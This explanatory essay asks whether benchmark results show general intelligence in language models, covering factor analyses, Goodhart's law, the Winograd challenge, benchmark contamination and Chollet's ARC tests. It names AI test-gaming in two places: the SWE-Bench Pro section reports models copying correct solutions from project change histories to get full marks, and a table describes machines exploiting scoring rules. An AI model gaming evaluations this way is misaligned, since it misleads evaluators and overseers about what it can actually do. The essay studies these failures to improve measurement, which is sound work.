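Ilić and Gignac treated these models as a psychologist would treat a sample of people. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies of one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591. They grouped the questions into twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

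Every test correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac found only this factor and a weaker one that combined reading with knowledge, rather than the four abilities that a standard theory of human intelligence had led them to expect.

Some of the difference from people comes from low random error and the similarity of the tests. Random error weakens correlations, and a model that answers hundreds of questions without tiring produces very little of it. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also alike, since all used text and most drew on one benchmark, MMLU. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". They also left open whether it reflects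 intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had learned in training.

Later work has found the same pattern in other collections of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

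### Ability or size?

Size is an obvious common influence on language models' scores across tests, and people have no equivalent. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and bigger models generally do better. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor. However, *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) calls size on its own an unreliable predictor of leaderboard scores.

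In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) set out to show that the factor largely reflected model size. He used the results of 4,395 models on nineteen tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as spotting sarcasm, following objects as they change places, and naming the shape that a piece of code draws. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors. Model size predicted about 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

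Kearns then built what he calls a *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences several abilities and those abilities determine the scores. In simplified form,

ability_k = w_k log(n) + the part that size doesn't explain

score_i = λ_i1 ability_1 + λ_i2 ability_2 + … + e_i

where n is the number of parameters and w_k says how much ability k depends on size. He also converted the scores so that the model would fit an S-shaped curve, because scores start near the level of random guessing, climb, and then level off.

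In this version the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with reasoning and a feel for meaning, and with keeping track of things over several steps. He concludes that the general factor was "illusory".

His own results don't support such a strong conclusion. When he fitted the S-shaped version without any information about size, it divided the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve rather than size seems to have broken up the dominant factor. More directly, subtracting the part of each score that size predicted lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlations among people's scores.

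Kearns also tested the three abilities by using them to predict models' scores on a task he had left out. His statistical model did better than an existing method on twelve of the nineteen tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance. Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one. His statistical model allows the three to correlate, and all of them rise with model size. Standard theories of human intelligence also include several broad abilities, and use a general factor, g, to explain why they correlate.

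Even a perfect correlation between test scores and a language model's size would not show whether larger models have more of one broad ability or just room for more separate skills. Among children aged five to fifteen, age predicts both vocabulary and skill at arithmetic, partly because older children think better. But age also predicts shoe size, so children with bigger feet know more words, only because both feet and vocabulary grow with age.

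### Shared training and shared ambitions

Release date can have the same effect as age. A sample that runs from the weak models of 2019 to the strong ones of 2025 will show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, because the later models do better on both. Krakauer looked at nineteen models with complete scores on five benchmarks and found that the first principal component, which is similar to the general factor, accounted for 90% of the variation. When he subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%, so most of the pattern remained.

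He names two other possible causes. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has absorbed more of it may do better on many subjects without being better at solving new problems. Companies also know the benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. Nineteen models are too few to separate these causes from a general ability.

Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised, but the evidence is thin. Part of it comes from only four models released since September 2024. He also finds that most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes the general component, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. Arithmetic alone would produce much of this. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so the remaining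 correlations must average about −1/4, close to the −0.24 he found.

The models are also less independent than people in a psychologist's sample. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) notes the models' limited diversity of origin and design. Many models on public leaderboards are adaptations of a few originals, and Ilić and Gignac could remove only the most obvious duplicates.

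Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do everything.

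Epoch AI found a small sign that improving a model at one kind of task doesn't necessarily improve it at others. The second-largest component, after the general one, was high for models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the models that scored highest on it were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming by AI agents, and the improvement had apparently not spread to mathematics by itself. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

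### The case for real generality

The factor studies used different models, tests and methods, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but all of them found one large factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Size of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of variation |
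| Kearns, ordinary factor model | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that his factors explain |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variation, or 77% without the trend over time |

People who take the correlations between benchmark scores as evidence of real generality can point out that they hold across very different subjects. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If each skill were independent of the others, we would expect a much bigger drop.

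The correlations also allow predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors accounted for over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Scores on five benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, programming and abstract puzzles, predicted a model's other scores with a median error of about four percentage points. The method worked nearly as well on 27 newly released models when it used only data from before each release. It would not work for chess programs, because their skill at chess does not predict their knowledge of chemistry.

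This is good evidence that language models are broadly capable, and it answers part of the objection from 2012. Language models now form a population of machines in which one score helps predict others, perhaps better than it would among people. Someone choosing between two of these models can reasonably use their science results to guess which will be better at programming.

However, the prediction covers only the kinds of task that people have made into benchmarks, which are largely the tasks developers want their models to do. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore describes the trait behind Epoch AI's combined index as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't suggest dropping the benchmarks whose results they can predict, since running one can still show where a model fails and whether it may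 have seen the questions before.

To tell its two worlds apart, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether the scores still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for a model.

To interpret a machine's narrow score as a psychologist interprets a vocabulary score, we also have to assume that the machine was built much like the ones whose scores were used to find the correlations. That is usually a fair assumption for a new general-purpose model from a familiar company. It would be a bad one for a model trained only on matrix puzzles, even if both models got the same score on those puzzles.

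## What happens to a test once machines are built to pass it?

Chess programs are the oldest example of machines that do very well at one test and nothing else. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon looked to chess for the core of human intellect. They had warned about a "wheel", a trick that would play well without explaining thought, and were not trying to build one. A history of computer chess in Dr. Dobb's credits them with the first program meant to imitate the play of human grandmasters.

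The chess programs that eventually won played by a different method from people. No machine can work through every possible game, since Claude Shannon calculated that there are about 10^120, so a typical program looks several moves ahead along a huge number of lines. It scores each resulting position with a formula that counts such things as pieces and the safety of the king, then picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster looks at a tiny fraction of that number and relies on judgement about which moves deserve attention. IBM's engineers wanted a machine that won, and fast search was an easier way to win than general reasoning.

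### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something, a line that Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) quote in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A score is a good sign of an ability as long as gaining the ability is the main way to raise the score. Once money or reputation depends on the score, people look for the easiest way to raise it. If there is an easier way than gaining the ability, they put their effort into that, and differences between scores come to reflect that effort. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes at least four mechanisms called Goodhart's law, and points out that the damage depends on how much power people apply to optimizing the measure.

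The one-factor model makes it possible to put numbers on the damage. A matrix test with a loading of 0.8 shares 0.8² = 64% of its variance with g, and everything else accounts for the other 36%. Suppose developers start training their systems for this test, some much harder than others, and call the effect on a system's score t:

x = 0.8 g + e + t

Suppose also that t is unrelated to g and e, and that its variance is 3, three times the original variance of the scores. The total variance rises from 1 to 4, while the part that comes from g is still 0.64. The share of the variance that g explains is now

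0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 + 3) = 0.16

or 16%. The loading has halved, from 0.8 to 0.4, and the correlation with a vocabulary test whose loading is 0.7 has halved too, from 0.56 to 0.28. A score two standard deviations above average used to suggest a vocabulary score of about 117 on the IQ scale, and now suggests about 108. The questions are the same as before, and no system has become less able.

How much a test loses when developers train for it depends largely on which of them train hardest. If they all trained equally hard, training would raise every system's score by the same amount. The ranking would be as informative as before, but the scores would be too high to compare with a person's. If the developers of the most able systems also trained hardest, the gains from training would rise with general ability, and the test would lose less. Competitive pressure therefore needn't make a benchmark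 useless for research. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, acknowledges Goodhart's warning but argues that benchmarks have driven progress and are worth preserving.

### Four routes to a false pass

The effect t can come from several sources. A learner driver could use a version of each.

| Route | How a learner driver might do it | How a machine does it |
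|---|---|---|
| Task-specific engineering | Practise only the examiner's usual route | Its developers build or train it for that one task |
| Contamination | See the theory questions beforehand | Its training data contain the test items or close copies |
| Cues in the items | Notice that the longest answer is usually right | It picks up patterns in the wording that give answers away |
| Exploiting the scoring rule | Turn towards the mirrors without looking, because the examiner counts head movements | It gets the marks without doing the task |

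Chess programs took the first route, as did the robots trained on each chore. It is harder to tell which route a system took when the test uses ordinary language, because a machine that has learned from a lot of text may have taken several at once.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than Turing's. It was meant to be easy to mark and hard to game. The machine reads a sentence containing an ambiguous pronoun and must work out what the pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People answer without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who used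 a similar pair of sentences in his 1972 thesis.

Levesque tried to block the shortcuts in advance. The two sentences in a pair differ by only a word or two, and testers pick one at random, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right only half the time. He ruled out pairs in which only one answer could make sense, as when women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic. He also ruled out pairs that a machine could solve by word association. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a machine could choose the car just because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 95%.

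*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had developed the challenge with Levesque. At its only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan's system scored 72.5% on the standard collection of 273 sentences, and another team's system scored 90.1% that November.

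The winning systems were language models trained on very large collections of text. Researchers then trained them further on sentences like those in the test, including a large set that online workers had written for the purpose. This task-specific engineering defeated the point of the test. As Kocijan and colleagues remark, nobody needs a program that solves Winograd schemas. The schemas were meant for testing programs said to understand pronouns in general.

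Some of the test sentences also still contained cues to the answer. A later check found that simple associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. A program that used these associations and guessed the other answers would still score only about 57%, so the associations alone can't explain a score of 90%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the high scores to a combination of lenient scoring, remaining cues, and knowledge leaking in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly.

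Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the Winograd Schema Challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They blame their own assumption that machines would have to use common sense to resolve the pronouns because people do. A model trained for the test might use the fact that small objects fit into large containers to interpret a pronoun, but be unable to use that fact for anything else. The collection was also too narrow. Davis could write only about three good schemas an hour, and the finished set had almost nothing about what people believe about one another's beliefs, or about crafts such as knitting. They doubt that any large set of short questions of a single type could do better, and suggest longer tasks with free-form answers, which are harder to mark.

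They found this defeat more sobering than the defeats at chess and Go. Most people play those games poorly without being any less intelligent, but nearly everyone can work out what a pronoun refers to.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to look for tricks that solved "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem" without any understanding. Eduard Hovy, another language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and a graduate student later did.

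A more recent experiment suggests that cues are still a problem. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded the sentences in WinoGrande, the large set from 2019, and every model tested did worse on the new versions. The models showed little sign of having memorised the originals, so the paper suggests that something in the original wording may have been helping them.

The 2022 verdict that language models often talk nonsense was about much weaker systems than today's. The method that beat the challenge, learning from huge amounts of text, later produced the models that passed Turing's test. In hindsight, a score of 90% in 2019 was a fair sign that the method could produce better systems, though it was poor evidence that the system tested had common sense.

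### Questions the model has already seen

Publishing a test online may add it to the training data of the next generation of models. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues call such contamination "basically inevitable", even if no developer deliberately trains on test questions.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of whether models could do software engineering. Each problem comes from an open-source project whose maintainers have already published a fix. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies hidden checks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used another model to probe GPT-5.2,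 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material, and all three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem word for word, for at least some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only its identification number.

Flaws in the benchmark made this worse. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden checks required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a model that remembered the original fix would pass where a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced a feature that the task required but didn't mention.

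Removing copies of test questions from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also learn from a question that is worded differently but has the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such equivalent questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming competitions. The standard filters combined caught about 11% of the equivalents for the harder set and less than 1% for MBPP.

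Spiesberger and colleagues then tested the effect of such training. They took 250 reasoning puzzles from a benchmark called MuSR and trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half of them. Its accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It improved just as much on the other half, though it had not seen reworked versions of those puzzles. On a separate set of detective puzzles, its accuracy stayed at about 28%. They call this *shallow generalization*, in which a model improves on new questions from the same benchmark but not on other tests of the same ability. This is a good example of the effect t in the equation above, and withholding half the questions would not have revealed it.

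The evidence for shallowness is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Guessing would score about 24% on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. With MBPP, training on equivalents also raised the score on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%. But a more realistic experiment supports the main finding. Accuracy on one half of the puzzles was still about ten or eleven points higher in three models when the 10,000 training examples included only four equivalents of each puzzle in the other half, compared with none. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the scores mix real improvement with shallow gains, and caution against dismissing the improvement as an illusion.

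Estimates of how common contamination is vary widely with the benchmark and the method. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects audits whose estimates range from about 16% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for Meta's Llama 2 to as much as 91.8% for some multilingual tests.

Contamination does not always raise a score by much. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that the advantage shrinks as a model trains further on fresh data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions, many of which are easy to find online. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 59% to 68%, when it should have fallen if the model had been relying on memorised wording. With so few questions, though, the rise may be chance.

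*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, concludes that testers can rarely rule out contamination as the cause of a high score, which makes the score weaker evidence of a capability. It reasonably stops short of attributing every high score to contamination.

### Copied answers and chosen scores

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic tasks, as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some rejected correct solutions, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. An independent audit, described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that models could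 solve 15% to 24% of the tasks only by guessing or remembering details they had not been given.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes. The checks covered only whether the code worked, so copying earned full marks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents in June. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

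Developers can also improve their results by choosing which ones to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month or so before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good and their ratings differed only by independent random error, the highest rating would still be too high, on average by about two standard deviations of that error.

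Several of the people who did this study disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. But *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* also criticises OpenAI for not disclosing that it had funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, until after it had advertised a new model's results on it. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, which gave it an opportunity to cheat but is not evidence that it did.

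### When the top scores converge

A benchmark also stops being informative when the best systems all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this *saturation* and measured it for 60 text benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s_1 and s_5, by the random error to expect in that gap, and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

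R = (s_1 − s_5) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

An index S near 1 means that the top five models are too close to tell apart. On a 400-question test where the best model gets 92%, S is about 0.95 if the fifth-best model gets 90%, and about 0.29 if it gets 80%.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The exact number means little because it depends on how random error is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20 (the square root), to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results. Other reasonable choices moved most benchmarks into a different category but hardly changed their order.

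Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, so Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy isn't enough to protect a benchmark. That may be right, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much. They also stress that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and every leading model gets nearly full marks, the models have probably mastered the task. But the index is the same whether the models gained the ability or took one of the routes to a false pass.

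### Moving the goalposts

Someone impressed by these machines may be losing patience with sceptics who dismiss each test once a machine passes it. Sceptics treated chess as a mark of intelligence until a machine won, and then called it mere search. They treated conversation as the real test until machines could converse, and then said it measured only humanlikeness. They said the Winograd schemas required common sense and the programming problems required skill, until models solved both. Everything a machine does relies on some mechanism, so a critic can always call that mechanism a trick. Neurons would also look like a trick to anyone who inspected them closely enough. If every pass discredits the test, no behaviour could change the critic's mind, and the critic should stop pretending that the argument is about evidence.

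There is a sound piece of reasoning behind this complaint. The probability that a system is general, before anyone tests it, is an average of what it would be after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each:

P(general) = P(pass) × P(general | pass) + P(fail) × P(general | fail)

If passing a test would not change the probability that a machine has common sense, then failing it cannot change that probability either. So anyone who cited machines' failures at Winograd schemas as evidence that they lacked common sense must also count success as some evidence that they have it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a machine without common sense was to pass.

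Shannon predicted the dispute in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, writing that success would force people "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow their concept of thinking further. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test, but he wrote in MIRI's explainer that he expected to pick a new working definition within twenty years, as AGI came closer.

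But the history is less damning than the complaint suggests. The best-known claims that chess would reveal the core of intelligence came from optimists such as Newell and Good. Two of the Winograd challenge's developers were among those who withdrew it. Revising a test after a surprising pass is also normal in other fields. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts experiments on animals for AI systems, notes that when an animal succeeds at a task, psychologists carefully rule out ways it could have learned to do so without the skill being tested.

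A revision is fair if the critic makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. A critic who thinks a system passed by a shortcut should name another task that the system will fail and that people with the ability can do, and should name it before anyone runs the experiment. Deep Blue's critics could have predicted that it would be useless at draughts, a simpler game, without reprogramming. People need to take the follow-up test as well, since a reworded question might be harder for everyone. The critic should also say what result would count in the machine's favour, and accept that result if it occurs.

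The same standard has to apply to failures. If the hidden checks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, then nobody can use the low scores of earlier models as evidence that those models couldn't program.

Test designers can save trouble by asking early whether a pass alone would convince them that a machine was intelligent. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier put this question to the organisers of the Winograd challenge. A "no" would have been a reason to look for a different test, or at least a second one, seven years before a machine reached 90%.

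Hofstadter's objection to the Winograd challenge meets most of these conditions, since he made it eight years before the systems that bore it out. If GPT-4o's score on those 100 questions had come from memorised wording, rewording them should have lowered it. It didn't, so critics who gave that explanation should drop it. They could still suspect soft contamination, because a reworded question has the same answer. But they would then need to make a new prediction, for instance that the model will do badly on equally difficult questions that experts wrote after its training ended.

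## Can a test measure the ability to learn instead of learned skills?

Critics who suspect that a machine passed a test by using a shortcut usually have to devise a new task afterwards. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a test in which every task is new from the start. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much of that skill as they like. They can build in prior knowledge, as chess programmers did when they wrote down what makes a position good, or provide practice, as roboticists do when they steer a robot through one chore hundreds of times. In both cases, observers can't tell from the system's performance how much it worked out for itself.

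Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two students get the same mark in an Italian exam. One started from nothing six weeks ago, and the other grew up speaking Spanish and has taken Italian lessons for four years. Most people would expect the first student to learn Hungarian faster.

### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

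intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

All three quantities are amounts of information, expressed as a share of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the training material doesn't supply. If the test only repeats situations from training, the shortest program that handles the training also handles the test, and the difficulty is 0. It approaches 1 as the test requires more that the training didn't. A system that has already seen the test questions therefore gets no credit for answering them.

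*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system had before it started learning. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. Repeated information counts each time until the system has absorbed it, so a system that needs the same lesson ten times accumulates ten lessons' worth of experience, and the total can exceed 1.

Take a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and two systems whose priors are both worth 0.3. One reaches the required skill after experience worth 0.9, and the other needs 2.7:

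0.6 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.5

0.6 / (0.3 + 2.7) = 0.2

They end up equally skilled, but the faster learner counts as two and a half times as intelligent on this task. The full formula also weights the tasks and averages over the courses of training that could bring a system to the required level.

If engineers build the whole solution into a program, its priors are 1 and its experience is 0, so the formula gives it 0.6, more than either learner. Chollet's definition avoids this problem by referring to previously unknown tasks, since nobody can build in the solution to a task they haven't thought of. The test therefore depends heavily on its designers choosing tasks that the engineers didn't anticipate.

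Nobody can calculate the measure for a real system. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and nobody could list all the relevant information stored in a language model. The formula is still useful as a guide to what a test should control.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning can also be disputed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. A machine that had slowly mastered every job on Nilsson's list would not be very intelligent by Chollet's definition, though many people would call it generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, makes no deduction for what a system knew beforehand. The formula also has no term for computation, so a system's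 score doesn't fall if it thinks for a week about each question.

### One puzzle

With the paper, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the first version of which is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every square of the answer has to be right.

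Here is a simple puzzle of this kind, with letters for colours and dots for black squares.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test

. R . .    . . . .     . . B .    . . . .     Y . . .
. . . .    . . . .     . . . .    . . . .     R . . B
. . . . -> . . . .     . . . . -> . . B .     . . . . -> ?
. . . .    . R . .     . . G .    . . G .     . . . G
```

Several rules fit the first example. The red square might move down three rows, or the whole grid might turn upside down. The second example rules out both, because moving the blue square down three rows would put it in the same cell as the green one, and turning the grid over would swap them. Both examples fit the rule that coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom or land on another square. Under this rule, red drops to the bottom of the first column in the test grid, yellow lands on red, and blue lands on green.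 No example showed one falling square landing on another, so the solver has to extend the rule to a new case.

The puzzle requires understanding that a square stays the same thing when it moves and that one thing can block another, but it doesn't require language or anything taught at school. Chollet limited the prior knowledge needed for ARC to this kind of "Core Knowledge", which also covers counting, simple geometry and the idea that things act towards goals. Developmental psychologists think people have the beginnings of this knowledge from birth or soon after. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one doesn't give the answer to the next. The organisers also keep some puzzles hidden for the final scoring.

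These precautions work better for people, who have rarely practised on coloured grids, than for machines. Even if a puzzle requires only core knowledge, a test-taker can use more. A company could train its system on a million generated puzzles in which squares fall, reflect, spread or change colour. The hidden puzzles would then be much less novel to the system, but ARC's scoring doesn't adjust for that practice. In terms of the formula, the test is designed to keep generalisation difficulty high, but it can't measure how much a machine's developers have added to the denominator.

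### From 5% to saturation

Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long private reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize said o3 showed an ability to adapt to novel tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which are meant for that purpose, so the result combined adaptation with practice.

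ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more complex puzzles, in which several rules may interact or a rule may depend on context. For example, a harder version of the falling puzzle might include a small key in one corner showing that red squares fall and blue ones rise, with nothing to mark it as a key. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, concludes that people can solve all of them without training.

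Contest entries have to run without internet access on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, at a cost that ARC Prize estimates at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 91.25% in the results released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with that score, and three other teams also passed the 85% threshold. Large commercial models, which face no such limits on hardware, had passed that threshold earlier. ARC Prize lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

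Many of these systems look for the rule much as a careful person would. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model separately write short programs that might transform the grids, then test them. In the falling puzzle, a program that turns the grid upside down would pass the first example but fail the second. Another stage inspects the proposed solutions and revises the answers. Such a system finds an answer by testing programs rather than recalling it, but which programs it tries depends on what the model has learned.

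Very narrow systems have also scored respectably. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using little besides the puzzles themselves. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program, which searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Faisal mentions a network that has 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

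None of these systems could do an everyday task such as following a recipe. Vakde's network should still do rather well on the efficiency part of Chollet's measure, because it starts with almost no knowledge and sees only about a thousand puzzles. Its scope is narrow, however, since it learns efficiently only within one family of puzzles. Vakde also notes that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles, which suggests that the evaluation puzzles' rules are less novel than intended. Scores of 30% or 40% are therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. Scores above 90% are harder to attribute to such narrow learning, because none of these small systems comes close to them.

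### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and replaced the earlier static puzzles with games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to sixteen colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a small shape move left, and guess that it controls that shape. Later it might find that touching a certain symbol rotates the shape, and that a level ends when the shape matches a pattern at the edge of the screen.

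ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) lists the abilities the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. The still puzzles needed hardly any exploration because they supplied the examples, whereas a player in the games has to act to get them.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the official measure compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. To score 100%, a system must finish every level of every game in no more actions than that baseline. A system that finishes a level by trying nearly everything gets only part of the credit.

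Counting actions matches Chollet's definition more closely than measuring the percentage of puzzles solved. Actions are the player's experience of the game, so counting them brings part of the formula's denominator into the score. It is only part because the count excludes everything the system learned before the game began.

The baseline is also high. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

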